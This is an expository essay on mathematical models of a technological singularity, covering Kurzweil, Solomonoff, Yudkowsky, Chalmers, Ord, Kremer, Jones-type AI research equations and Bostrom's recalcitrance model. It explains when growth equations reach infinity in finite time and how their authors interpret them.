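Kurzweil wanted a double exponential before Moravec wrote down the equation for it, and for a reason unrelated to avoiding infinity. In the 2001 essay, he reports that the computer speed a dollar buys had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of writing. A plain exponential has a constant doubling time, so it cannot fit these figures. To explain the acceleration, he let knowledge W grow in proportion to computer speed multiplied by total spending on computing, and assumed that spending grows exponentially. These equations give a double exponential, although the solution he printed in 2001 simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly. He corrected this in the 2005 book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*.

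Kurzweil's reasons for stopping at a double exponential are weaker. In his model, spending depends only on the date. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned this in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). He points out that growing knowledge could enlarge the economy that pays for the computers, and that any such feedback would produce a finite-time singularity. "Any" is slightly too strong, because feedback through a logarithm would give Kurzweil's later equation, whose solution stays finite. But if spending rose with even the tenth root of knowledge, the exponent would be 1.1 and the singularity would return. Kurzweil himself writes that more resources go into a technology as it becomes more cost effective, and that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow, but he leaves both links out of the equation.

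Kurzweil also makes computer speed proportional to knowledge, and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* he calls that assumption conservative, because innovations generally multiply one another's effects. Moravec had used the same argument to support V = exp(W), and Kurzweil reaches the same result when he follows it. If knowledge grows at a rate of C^W, with C greater than 1, it becomes infinite at t = 1/ln C. He adds that "even the modest" dW/dt = W² has a singularity, as does any power of W above 1. He sets these equations aside because it is "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" given apparently finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far match a double exponential.

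Only after this does he offer a theory that leads to the finite equation. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network grows as the square of the number of its users, n. If knowledge worked that way, its growth rate would be W² and it would blow up. Kurzweil thinks Metcalfe's rule overstated, because when the internet doubles in size its value to him goes up but does not double. He estimates that each user's benefit grows as log n, so that the whole network is worth n log n. Applied to knowledge, this gives dW/dt = W + W log W, which is Moravec's equation for the double exponential. (The appendix prints the solution as exp(e^t) and omits the −1.)

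However, the premise also fits functions other than the logarithm. If each user's benefit grew as the square root of n, doubling the network would raise that benefit by 41 per cent, which also fits "goes up but does not double". The growth rate of knowledge would then be W^1.5, and W, starting at 1, would become infinite at t = 2. Kurzweil says one can show that the logarithm is a reasonable estimate, but he doesn't show it. He also doesn't explain why the value of a network to its users should indicate how fast existing knowledge produces more.

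Kurzweil's remarks in the exchange with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, have the same structure. He finds a power greater than 1 "difficult to justify on theoretical grounds". He says an analysis "points to a log exponent", then adds that he believes its parts can be justified. In Sandberg's summary, Kurzweil thought the data might be enough to support a double exponential, and he tentatively ruled out anything faster because he found infinite information unlikely.

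It seems fair to conclude that the data led Kurzweil from an exponential to a double exponential, and that he stayed there largely because he was reluctant to accept an infinity. The first reason he gives in the appendix is that resources are finite. But this is a poor reason for choosing between the double exponential and the hyperbola, because finite resources rule out both in the long run. By his fitted formula for computing, which never becomes infinite, $1,000 would buy 10^90 calculations per second by about 2131, which is his own estimate of what the whole universe can support. Kurzweil accepts that physical limits will matter within a couple of centuries, so he already treats his preferred equation as one that holds for a while and then fails, and he could have treated an equation with a pole in the same way.

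Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and John Paul Gonzales of the Santa Fe Institute make a similar criticism in *The singularity as a phase transition* (2011). They write that Kurzweil derives hyperbolic growth and "promptly dismisses" it because he takes the infinity at face value. He reads the equation literally even though he insists that the word "singularity" is a metaphor. Like Goodman, they treat the pole as a sign that the trend must break down before reaching it.

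His better argument is therefore the fit to data, but the evidence for it has become less clear. In a double exponential, doubling times shrink by a constant proportion (in his formula they halve every 57 years), whereas in a hyperbola they fall in a straight line to zero. Doubling times of three, two and one years are too few and too rounded to distinguish the two curves, and Nagy and colleagues report that, more often than not, a hyperbola fits the history of information technology better.

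More recent figures raise the opposite doubt, whether growth is still accelerating. The 2001 formula implies that the computing a dollar buys should have risen about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. Kurzweil now puts the increase since 2005 at about 11,200-fold, after inflation, with a doubling roughly every sixteen months. His new chart shows the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth. He chose the machines for the two charts differently, so the comparison is rough. The LessWrong post *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* adds a recent graphics card to Kurzweil's older plot and finds that the accelerating trend continued to 2023, but it acknowledges other analyses that put the doubling time at two to three years. If Kurzweil's later figure is right, computing per dollar has grown more slowly since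 2005 than the rate his formula gives for 2005 itself, and the logarithmic factor has not appeared in the data.

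## Ever shorter steps that sum to a finite date: Solomonoff, Yudkowsky and Chalmers

Kurzweil and Moravec disagreed about which equation describes the growth of computing, but an argument for infinite growth can also start from a rule for how long each step of progress takes, without fitting a curve. If machines design their own successors, and faster machines do this work faster, the steps get shorter, and infinitely many of them may fit into a few years. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, calls this a speed explosion. He describes a version in which speed and intelligence both become infinite, says that physics rules it out, and then argues for a singularity that doesn't require either to be infinite.

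### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of design work, and that from some date onwards the designers are programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. The running total is 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 3.875 years, and so on. It always falls short of four years by the length of the latest doubling.

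| Doublings completed | Speed, compared with the start | Time left before the four-year mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years |
| 5 | 32 | 46 days |
| 10 | 1,024 | 34 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 minutes |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.12 seconds |

The designers finish any finite number of doublings before the four years are up, so this is a finite-time singularity. At the end of each step, the speed equals 4 divided by the number of years left, so the points lie on a hyperbola.

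Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this version of the argument in a 1996 web essay, which Chalmers quotes. He assumed that computing speed doubles every two "subjective years", or years as the machines experience them. He then listed the intervals between doublings, from two years down to 1.5 months, followed by an ellipsis and the word "Singularity". The word here marks the point at which an infinite series of doublings would be complete, which is much closer to the literal reading than anything in Vinge or Kurzweil. By 2010, however, the essay was labelled "obsolete", and Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky's later work endorses neither its forecast of a singularity by 2021 nor its argument from hardware trends.

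The infinity also depends on whose clock we use, as the phrase "subjective years" implies. By the machines' own clock, every doubling takes two years, so their speed grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. Only people outside, who count ordinary years, would put the infinity at year four. This resembles a coordinate singularity. Sandberg notes something similar about the physicist Frank Tipler, possibly the one theorist who does expect infinite progress. Tipler predicts that a collapsing universe will hold infinite information. The collapse takes a finite time by a physical clock, but the minds inside would never experience its end.

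### Solomonoff's equations

Chalmers credits the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen once machines as capable as human computer scientists could be had for money. His model has two quantities. The first, c, is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. The second, x, is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. People spend money on machines at a constant rate R, so the community grows at the rate

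dc/dt = Rx.

The community in turn makes computing cheaper. Solomonoff assumed that the relative growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community:

(dx/dt)/x = Ac.

He set A at 0.1733, which makes x double every four years while c is 1. When the machines match the human community, c is 2 and x doubles every two years.

To solve the equations, write the second one as dx/dt = Acx and multiply by R. Because Rx is dc/dt, this gives R(dx/dt) = Ac(dc/dt), and the right-hand side is the rate of change of Ac²/2. So Rx and Ac²/2 grow in step and always differ by the same amount, which the starting values fix at R − A/2. Putting this back into the first equation gives

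dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, its growth rate is close to a constant times c², as in the equation dx/dt = x², so c reaches infinity in finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated that this would take 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg repeats his figures. Integrating the equation for c directly gives 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, a difference of five to seven weeks that does not affect the argument. Even cutting the spending to a hundredth multiplies the time to infinity by less than five.

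Diminishing returns to research do not easily remove the infinity either. If crowding made the improvement rate of x grow only as the square root of c, the same steps would give a growth rate for c close to a constant times c^1.5, and c would still become infinite in finite time. Solomonoff suspected that returns would increase. In an afterthought to the article, he argued that a machine with n times the capacity would do more than n times as much science, because its parts could share ideas more fully than two scientists can by talking.

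In Solomonoff's equations, the number of researchers (or their equivalent in machines) becomes infinite, but he did not believe this would happen. He wrote that such infinities usually indicate that the equations break down as the infinity approaches. In particular, he expected the cost of computing to stop falling exponentially. That fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He thought the technologies then in sight could sustain it for several more orders of magnitude, but that expecting it to continue further rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

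Solomonoff's actual forecast was finite. He guessed that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. If people then spent $10 million a year, R would be 0.1 and the infinity would be about 11 years away. He wrote that infinity was "a bit high" but thought growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years very likely. He compared the effect to giving people relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and digital computers in a single year.

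In his model, c takes 5.3 years to reach 2 and 9.8 years to reach 10, and it reaches 100 with about six weeks to go. By then a dollar has to buy about 8,700 times as much computing as it did when the 11 years began. The forty years before those 11 already needed a thousandfold improvement, so even the finite forecast depends on computing becoming almost nine million times cheaper after 1985. Critics can dispute that strong assumption without mentioning infinity.

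### Chalmers's infinite sequence

Chalmers combines the speed explosion with Good's intelligence explosion. Either could happen without the other, but suppose that a machine of greater than human intelligence can, within two subjective years, build one that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, and that every successor can do the same. The generations take 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into four ordinary years. Intelligence that keeps growing by 10 per cent has no upper limit, so both speed and intelligence pass every finite level before the four years end. Chalmers writes that this "would truly deserve the name 'singularity'".

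Immediately afterwards he says that it can't happen, because nobody can expect the rule to hold indefinitely if relativity and quantum mechanics are correct, or even if the universe is classical and has finite energy. He thinks speed and intelligence might still reach physical limits, and that human brains are probably nowhere near them. The result would not be a singularity in the strict mathematical or physical sense, but he considers it similar enough that the name is "not altogether inappropriate". This has led to the charge that he wants both the literal and the figurative reading.

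Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, it is a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses a sense between these, which he calls the core one and which refers to Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly define the term as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. On this definition, a proof that nothing can become infinite would not rule out a singularity.

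Chalmers gave up the literal sense with some regret. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries on the article, he recalls first encountering the combined explosion on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He was fascinated by the idea that all of history might converge at one point, and he then considered it essential to the singularity. He says he is a little disappointed that the idea has become less prominent in later discussions.

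### The argument that needs only finitely many steps

The main argument in Chalmers's article has three premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning machines at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

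Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++. He gives only loose timing, allowing centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that we will be able to simulate a human brain, and that if evolution could produce intelligence without any foresight, people should manage it faster. For the second, he argues that whatever method produces AI will probably be one that we can improve, or will soon lead us to one. (He grants that not every method is like this. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody gets more intelligent babies by getting better at it.)

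Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not define a defeater as whatever prevents a singularity, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. He thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People may decide not to build AI+, or AI+ may realise that creating successors is not in its interest.

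The third premise relies on a sequence of machines. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some amount, δ, and each later machine is more intelligent than its builder by at least δ. As first stated, the sequence never ends, and this is the only infinite element in the main argument. Even an endless sequence would not amount to a mathematical singularity, because this version of the argument includes no assumption about how long the steps take.

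The sequence also doesn't have to be endless. Chalmers accepts that people may reasonably doubt whether the rule holds "all the way to infinity", so he allows a version limited to, say, 100 steps, as long as they are enough to reach superintelligence. If δ is a ratio and AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, then 7 generations are enough if each doubles the intelligence of the last, 49 if each adds 10 per cent, and 95 if each adds 5 per cent.

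Suppose that in the combined explosion each generation still takes two subjective years and adds 10 per cent, but the machines stop getting faster once they reach a certain speed.

| Greatest speed-up the machines can reach | Time until intelligence is 100 times the starting level |
|---|---|
| None | 98 years |
| 8 times | 15 years |
| 1,024 times | 4 years and 26 days |
| No limit | just under 4 years |

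Without a limit, the 49th generation would have to do all its design work in about 0.2 millionths of a second, in which light travels less than 70 metres. Physical limits would surely stop the speed-up before then. But stopping it at 1,024 times would delay the hundredfold increase by less than a month. Even if the machines could never run more than eight times faster, the whole process would take 15 years, which easily satisfies Chalmers's "within decades". The conclusion that people would end up far behind therefore hardly depends on the speed-up being infinite.

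The weakest point of the argument is the table's assumption that every generation achieves its 10 per cent increase. Chalmers calls this assumption a proportionality thesis, the thesis that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers how it might fail. If an increase of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

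The AI researcher Drew McDermott similarly objected that a series of ever smaller increases will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions already require each increase to be at least δ. This is correct, but it leaves open whether a machine can always build a successor at least δ better than itself. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument on this question and that the prospects for a full-blown singularity may depend largely on the answer.

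He offers some support for the thesis by arguing that modest differences in ability between people can make a huge difference to what they design. Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This is evidence that better designers make much better things, but it is weaker evidence that the advantage persists through dozens of generations, because Turing's computer did not design a better computer.

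A teacher in the audience at Berkeley put the worry to Chalmers as a parody. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers thinks the parody is worth thinking about. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the capacity of the brain may eventually limit what teaching can achieve. Anyone who accepts Good's argument, in either its finite or its infinite version, has to explain why designing AI is different.

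Chalmers also has a fallback argument that relies on the speed and number of minds. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in the five years of the Manhattan Project. He thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, even if no single mind inside it were much cleverer than ours. Fitting five years into one second means working about 158 million times faster, which takes fewer than 28 doublings of speed.

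### Ord's theorem on generation time

Solomonoff's equations are continuous, so each machine starts making computers cheaper as soon as it is bought. In Chalmers's sequence, a machine has to finish its successor before the next generation can begin. The philosopher Toby Ord works out how much this difference matters in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He calls the time for one pass through a self-improvement loop the "generation time" and lets it vary between generations.

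Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold. First, the generation times must have a finite sum, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who devised paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Second, capability must grow without bound from generation to generation.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many generations finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the sum is finite but capability never passes some ceiling, capability is still finite when the series ends. If the sum is finite and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many generations finish by a definite date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

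Chalmers's infinite sequence satisfies both conditions. If we keep his halving generation times but let the increases in intelligence shrink from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, infinitely many generations still finish within four years, but intelligence rises by only 21 per cent in total and there is no singularity. A bouncing ball can likewise complete infinitely many bounces without going any higher.

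The first condition can hold even if speed doesn't double each time. Ord credits Moravec with noticing that it is enough for the second generation of machines to be 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the nth n² times. If the first generation takes two years, the whole infinite series takes about 3.3 years. But if the nth generation is only n times as fast as the first, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. Even then, the millionth generation would be a million times as fast as the first and would finish after about 29 years.

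A process must meet both conditions, however easily it meets one of them. Ord describes a process whose generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of a time unit, and each generation multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then, after the fourth generation at about t = 2.1, a number with 620 digits. It never becomes infinite, because the generation times add up to infinity. In his other example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a time unit and adds only 1/n to capability. This process does reach infinity, at about t = 100.6, although one time unit earlier capability has risen by only about 460.

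A minimum generation time rules out a singularity. The equation dx/dt = x², starting from 1, reaches infinity at t = 1. If improvement instead comes in yearly generations, each adding the square of the current value, the value goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five years. After ten years, it has 209 digits. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, but the value is finite at every date. Shortening the generation to a day or a second would make growth faster but still not produce an infinity, because only finitely many generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

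In this example, the doubling time shrinks towards zero. The value doubles once in the first year and about 346 times in the tenth, or almost once a day. The generation time stays at one year throughout, but someone who tracked only the doubling time might conclude that a singularity was coming. Ord argues that doubling times can show whether growth is super-exponential, but only generation times can show whether it is heading for infinity. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

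He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. A loop in which AI improves AI could take decades if it involves a new way of printing chips, months if it involves better training methods, or seconds if it involves changes to the software around a finished model. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes.

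Yudkowsky's rule that every doubling takes two subjective years doesn't allow for delays that stay the same length in ordinary time. By the twentieth doubling, the designers would be about a million times as fast as they were at the start, and one day's wait for a chip factory would feel to them like 2,900 years. If every generation needs that one day, the steps never get shorter than a day, and speed no longer becomes infinite at a finite date.

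Ord sketches what might happen instead. Progress starts as an exponential at the pace of human researchers. As machines take over and the generation time falls, growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time can fall no further, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as capability nears its own limit. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes capability will actually become infinite. He doesn't find the lack of a singularity reassuring, however, because even if AI only made research run ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

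## Growth equations that reach infinity and how their authors read them

A self-improvement loop with a minimum generation time cannot reach infinity by any date, but most mathematical models of explosive growth leave the generation time out. In these models, progress feeds back on itself at every instant, so whether growth reaches infinity depends only on how strong the feedback is. Economists have written such equations for population, technology and, more recently, AI that does its own research. Hardly any of them expect a real infinity, but they disagree about what to do with an equation that produces one. Some discard it, while others keep it as a description of growth only up to a point.

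### A test for blow-up

Suppose that a quantity x grows at a rate that depends only on its current size, so that dx/dt = f(x), and that f(x) is positive at every size from the starting value up. If x is growing by f(x) units a year, a small gain dx takes dx/f(x) years. As Ord explains, we can add up these times over the whole climb from the starting value x₀:

T = ∫ dx/f(x), taken from x₀ to infinity.

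If the integral is finite, x passes every finite level before T; otherwise, x remains finite at every date.

Suppose x starts at 1 when t = 0 and grows at the rate dx/dt = x^p. When p = 1, the time to reach a level X is log X, which grows without limit as X does. When p is greater than 1, x reaches infinity at t = 1/(p − 1), which gives the dates Moravec found, t = 1 for x² and t = 10 for x^1.1. The table divides the growth into tenfold increases and also includes the rate x(1 + log x), which produces the double exponential that Kurzweil preferred.

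| Increase in x | Time if f(x) = x | Time if f(x) = x(1 + log x) | Time if f(x) = x^1.1 | Time if f(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.30 | 1.19 | 2.06 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 100 | 2.30 | 0.53 | 1.63 | 0.09 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 2.30 | 0.26 | 1.03 | 0.0009 |
| 1 to infinity | infinite | infinite | 10 | 1 |

In every row but the last, x(1 + log x) gives faster growth than x^1.1, but only x^1.1 reaches infinity in finite time. Its growth rate becomes the larger of the two when x passes about 5 × 10^15. The test therefore depends on how f(x) behaves at sizes that nobody has observed. If growth followed x² up to a million and then settled into an exponential, all the data below a million would fit an equation that reaches infinity in finite time, even though the actual growth never would. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that,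 without strong assumptions about the form of f(x), measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

With a power law, the present growth rate and the exponent p determine when x reaches infinity. If x is now growing at a relative rate g per year, it reaches infinity in 1/((p − 1)g) years. A quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year now would reach infinity in 50 years if p = 2, 100 years if p = 1.5 and 500 years if p = 1.1.

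Moravec's equation for knowledge when computers do all the work, dx/dt = e^x, is an extreme example of how little we can infer about size from the date. If x starts at 1 and we measure time in years, x becomes infinite after about 134 days, but one second before that it is only 17.3.

### Kremer's population model

A widely quoted growth model with a finite-time singularity, from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), concerns people rather than machines. It combines two ideas. The first is that technology is non-rival, meaning one person's use of an invention does not stop anyone else from using it, so a larger population should produce faster technological change. The second is Thomas Malthus's argument that technology limits population, because the number of people rises to what the available methods of production can support.

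Sandberg sets out the equations. Write L for population and A for technology. The relative growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people who might invent something:

(dA/dt)/A = BL.

Output is proportional to (AL)^(1 − α), where α lies between 0 and 1, and output per person stays at a fixed subsistence level. For that to hold, L has to rise in proportion to A^((1 − α)/α). The relative growth rate of population is then (1 − α)/α times that of technology, which gives

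dL/dt = [B(1 − α)/α] L².

This is the power law with p = 2, so population and technology both become infinite at a finite date. The square appears only because a larger population speeds up technological growth and better technology allows a larger population. Technology would grow exponentially if population were fixed, and population would not grow at all if technology were fixed.

A feedback loop can also produce an infinity when every link in it has diminishing returns. Sandberg describes an extension in which research uses capital as well as labour, and knowledge grows in proportion to K^β × A^θ, where K is capital and A is existing knowledge. Even with a fixed population, growth can reach infinity in a finite time if β + θ is greater than 1. With both exponents at 0.6, for example, doubling either capital or knowledge raises the output of research by only about 52 per cent. But a richer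 economy buys more capital, which produces more knowledge, which makes the economy richer still.

Kremer tested the model on historical data, which contain no infinity. He found that, over most of history, the growth rate of population was proportional to its level. He also found that, among societies with no possibility of technological contact, those with larger initial populations had faster technological change and population growth. If this second finding is right, it is direct evidence for the link between people and ideas, but not evidence that the link will hold at population sizes far outside the historical record.

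### Growth explosions with and without an infinity

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones use "growth explosion" for two cases. In the first, growth rates rise without bound but remain finite at every date. In the second, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

An economy in which machines do all the work of production can grow faster and faster without its growth rate ever becoming infinite. Suppose output equals A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology, and people reinvest a fixed share s of output. Ignoring wear and tear, the growth rate of the machine stock is sA. If A is constant, growth is exponential, though it could be very fast. Trammell and Korinek, in a review of growth under transformative AI, conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise the growth rate dramatically.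 If human researchers also improve A by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate of the machine stock doubles every 35 years. A growth rate that started at 10 per cent a year would reach 20 per cent after 35 years and about 10,000 per cent after 350, but it would always be finite.

For growth to reach infinity in a finite time, technology has to speed up its own improvement. Suppose machines do the research and the level of technology, A, increases at a rate proportional to A^1.5. If A is growing by 2 per cent a year today, it reaches infinity in 100 years.

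A forecast of finite growth could still be wrong about how much growth is possible, since an annual rate of 10,000 per cent would need an extraordinary supply of materials and energy.

Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about automated research than about automated production. They write that automating research would accelerate the transformation but might not produce it on its own. Research may have diminishing returns as new ideas get harder to find, and it is unclear whether the number of machine researchers would grow fast enough to compensate.

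### When AI does the research

Recent models of this race start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In the form that Ord gives, knowledge or efficiency A grows according to

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β).

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort, since twice as many people working at once usually achieve less than twice as much. The exponent β is positive and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

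Now let AI systems do all the research, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. The number of AI researchers is then C × A, where C is the amount of computing available, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many. Substituting C × A for L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

If C stays constant, this is a power law again, and it reaches infinity in finite time when λ is greater than β. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that efficiency is growing at a relative rate of 100 per cent a year when AI takes over. If β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and efficiency reaches infinity in five years. If β is 0.6, growth stays exponential forever, and if β is 0.7, it is slower than exponential. A modest error in the estimate of β can therefore change whether the equation reaches infinity.

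Here the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run goes to infinity. Taken literally, an infinite A would mean that a researcher could run on no computing at all. Ord notes that this models an explosion in labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research to make itself more intelligent.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how people try to determine whether λ exceeds β by comparing how fast algorithms improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Under Jones's equation, if A and research effort both grow at steady rates, the growth rate of A multiplied by β must equal the growth rate of research effort multiplied by λ. If effort rose by 20 per cent a year and algorithms improved by 30 per cent, λ would be one and a half times β, and the loop would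 explode once AI did all the research.

This comparison gives only the ratio of λ to β, but the date depends on the difference between them. If efficiency were growing by 30 per cent a year at the handover, a ratio of 1.5 would put the infinity 33 years away with λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, but 11 years away with λ at 0.9 and β at 0.6. The method also assumes that an exponent estimated from human research teams will still hold for vastly more AI researchers working in parallel. Research that cannot easily be divided among them could delay the explosion, a difficulty that Epoch AI's title refers to.

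Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the model to several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better chips help people who write software. This technological feedback loop operates alongside an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent AI progress, a singularity arrives within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The result holds even with bottlenecks, provided that tasks are automated fast enough.

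Davidson and colleagues define "explosive" as superexponential, so their general condition for explosive growth does not require believing in an infinite quantity. The six-year figure is easier to misread, because the date of a singularity does not tell a reader what life would be like in the fifth year. That depends on the path of growth. In a simple power law that reaches infinity in six years, x grows sixfold in the first five years if the exponent is 2, about 1,300-fold if it is 1.25, and about 60 million-fold if it is 1.1. Their model is more complicated, but the point about dates also applies to it.

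### Bostrom's eighteen months

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a model with an even nearer date in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the model, a system's intelligence increases at a rate equal to what he called optimization power (the effort applied to improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement).

If recalcitrance is constant and the system supplies all the effort in proportion to its own intelligence, growth is exponential. Bostrom then considered a case in which recalcitrance falls. Suppose that outside effort, c, stays constant and yet doubles the system's intelligence every 18 months, roughly in line with past improvements in hardware and software. For constant effort to keep producing doublings, recalcitrance must fall in proportion to 1/I, so that dI/dt = cI. Once the system contributes effort equal to its own intelligence, the equation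 becomes

dI/dt = (c + I)I.

The crossover comes when I equals c, at which point the system contributes as much as everyone else combined. From then on, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after exactly 18 months, which is how long one doubling would have taken with outside effort alone. After 17 months it is only about 25 times its starting level, and it passes a thousand times that level 19 hours before it becomes infinite.

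Bostrom did not take the last part of this curve literally. He said the assumption about recalcitrance would fail as the system approached the physical limits to information processing, if not sooner. His argument depends on the system pulling far ahead of people, which happens in this model while intelligence is still finite. The weak point is the assumption that, before those limits, improvement keeps getting easier as fast as the system gets more intelligent. If recalcitrance stayed constant after the crossover, intelligence would take about 10.5 months to double and more than 13 years to grow a thousandfold, instead of just under 18 months.

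### Rejecting a model because it reaches infinity

Sandberg observes that published growth models usually avoid explosive growth because economists choose equations for knowledge that rule it out. He quotes Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen (2007), who make this restriction explicit. They follow Robert Solow, one of the founders of modern growth theory, in holding that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time. They add that knowledge may approach zero as we look further into the past, but must not reach zero at any finite date.

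Hakenes and Irmen apply the two conditions to a power law for knowledge. If the exponent is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite future date, and if it is below 1, knowledge was zero at a finite past date. Only an exponent of exactly 1 meets both conditions, so they conclude that knowledge grows exponentially.

If knowledge is growing by 2 per cent a year, an exponent of 1.5 makes it infinite in 100 years, and an exponent of 0.5 implies that it was zero 100 years ago. Both are absurd as accounts of all time. But over the next ten years, knowledge grows by 21 per cent with an exponent of 0.5, 22 per cent with the exponential and 23 per cent with an exponent of 1.5. The equations' implications a century away are not a sensible basis for choosing between these ten-year forecasts.

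The criterion makes sense for a theory of growth over unlimited time. But even there it is an odd test, because an exponential, like Kurzweil's preferred curve, passes it and still gives impossible values. At 2 per cent a year, knowledge would grow by a factor of about 10^87 in 10,000 years. If economists use the criterion to exclude explosive equations at the outset, explosions are rare in their published models partly because of that choice, so their rarity isn't independent evidence that explosions don't happen.

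### Keeping the model and limiting its range

Sandberg thinks a model with an infinity may fit present or near-future growth well and stop applying later, when factors it leaves out become important. He sees no reason why a highly simplified model of a complicated process should hold forever, and he thinks its plausibility depends more on how well it fits the past and present than on its unrealistic behaviour in the future.

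Ord reaches the same position by comparing hyperbolic growth with exponential growth. People use exponentials to model the early part of processes that they know will level off, and he thinks hyperbolas can be used the same way. A hyperbola will probably stop being accurate sooner than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a lower level, because growth may cover an enormous range of capability in that short time.

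Johansen and Sornette, the physicists whose population paper Vinge listed in his notes, make a stronger claim than Sandberg or Ord. In a passage that Sandberg quotes, they agree that singularities are idealisations that don't exist in reality, but say that these "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", which they compare to a phase transition, such as water freezing. If an equation has to fail before a certain date, something it omits must become important by then, but the change need not be abrupt or matter much to anyone.

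In a model of city growth by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007), which Sandberg summarises, larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, so a city with enough resources grows towards a finite-time singularity. Bettencourt and colleagues do not think a city can reach it. They expect the city to run short of resources first and then collapse, unless some innovation changes the limits and starts a new cycle of growth. The singularity therefore sets a deadline for that innovation. Each cycle has to be shorter than the last, because a larger city approaches its next singularity sooner. If returns to size have an exponent of 1.2, for example, a city that begins a cycle ten times larger has only 63 per cent as long to find its next innovation.

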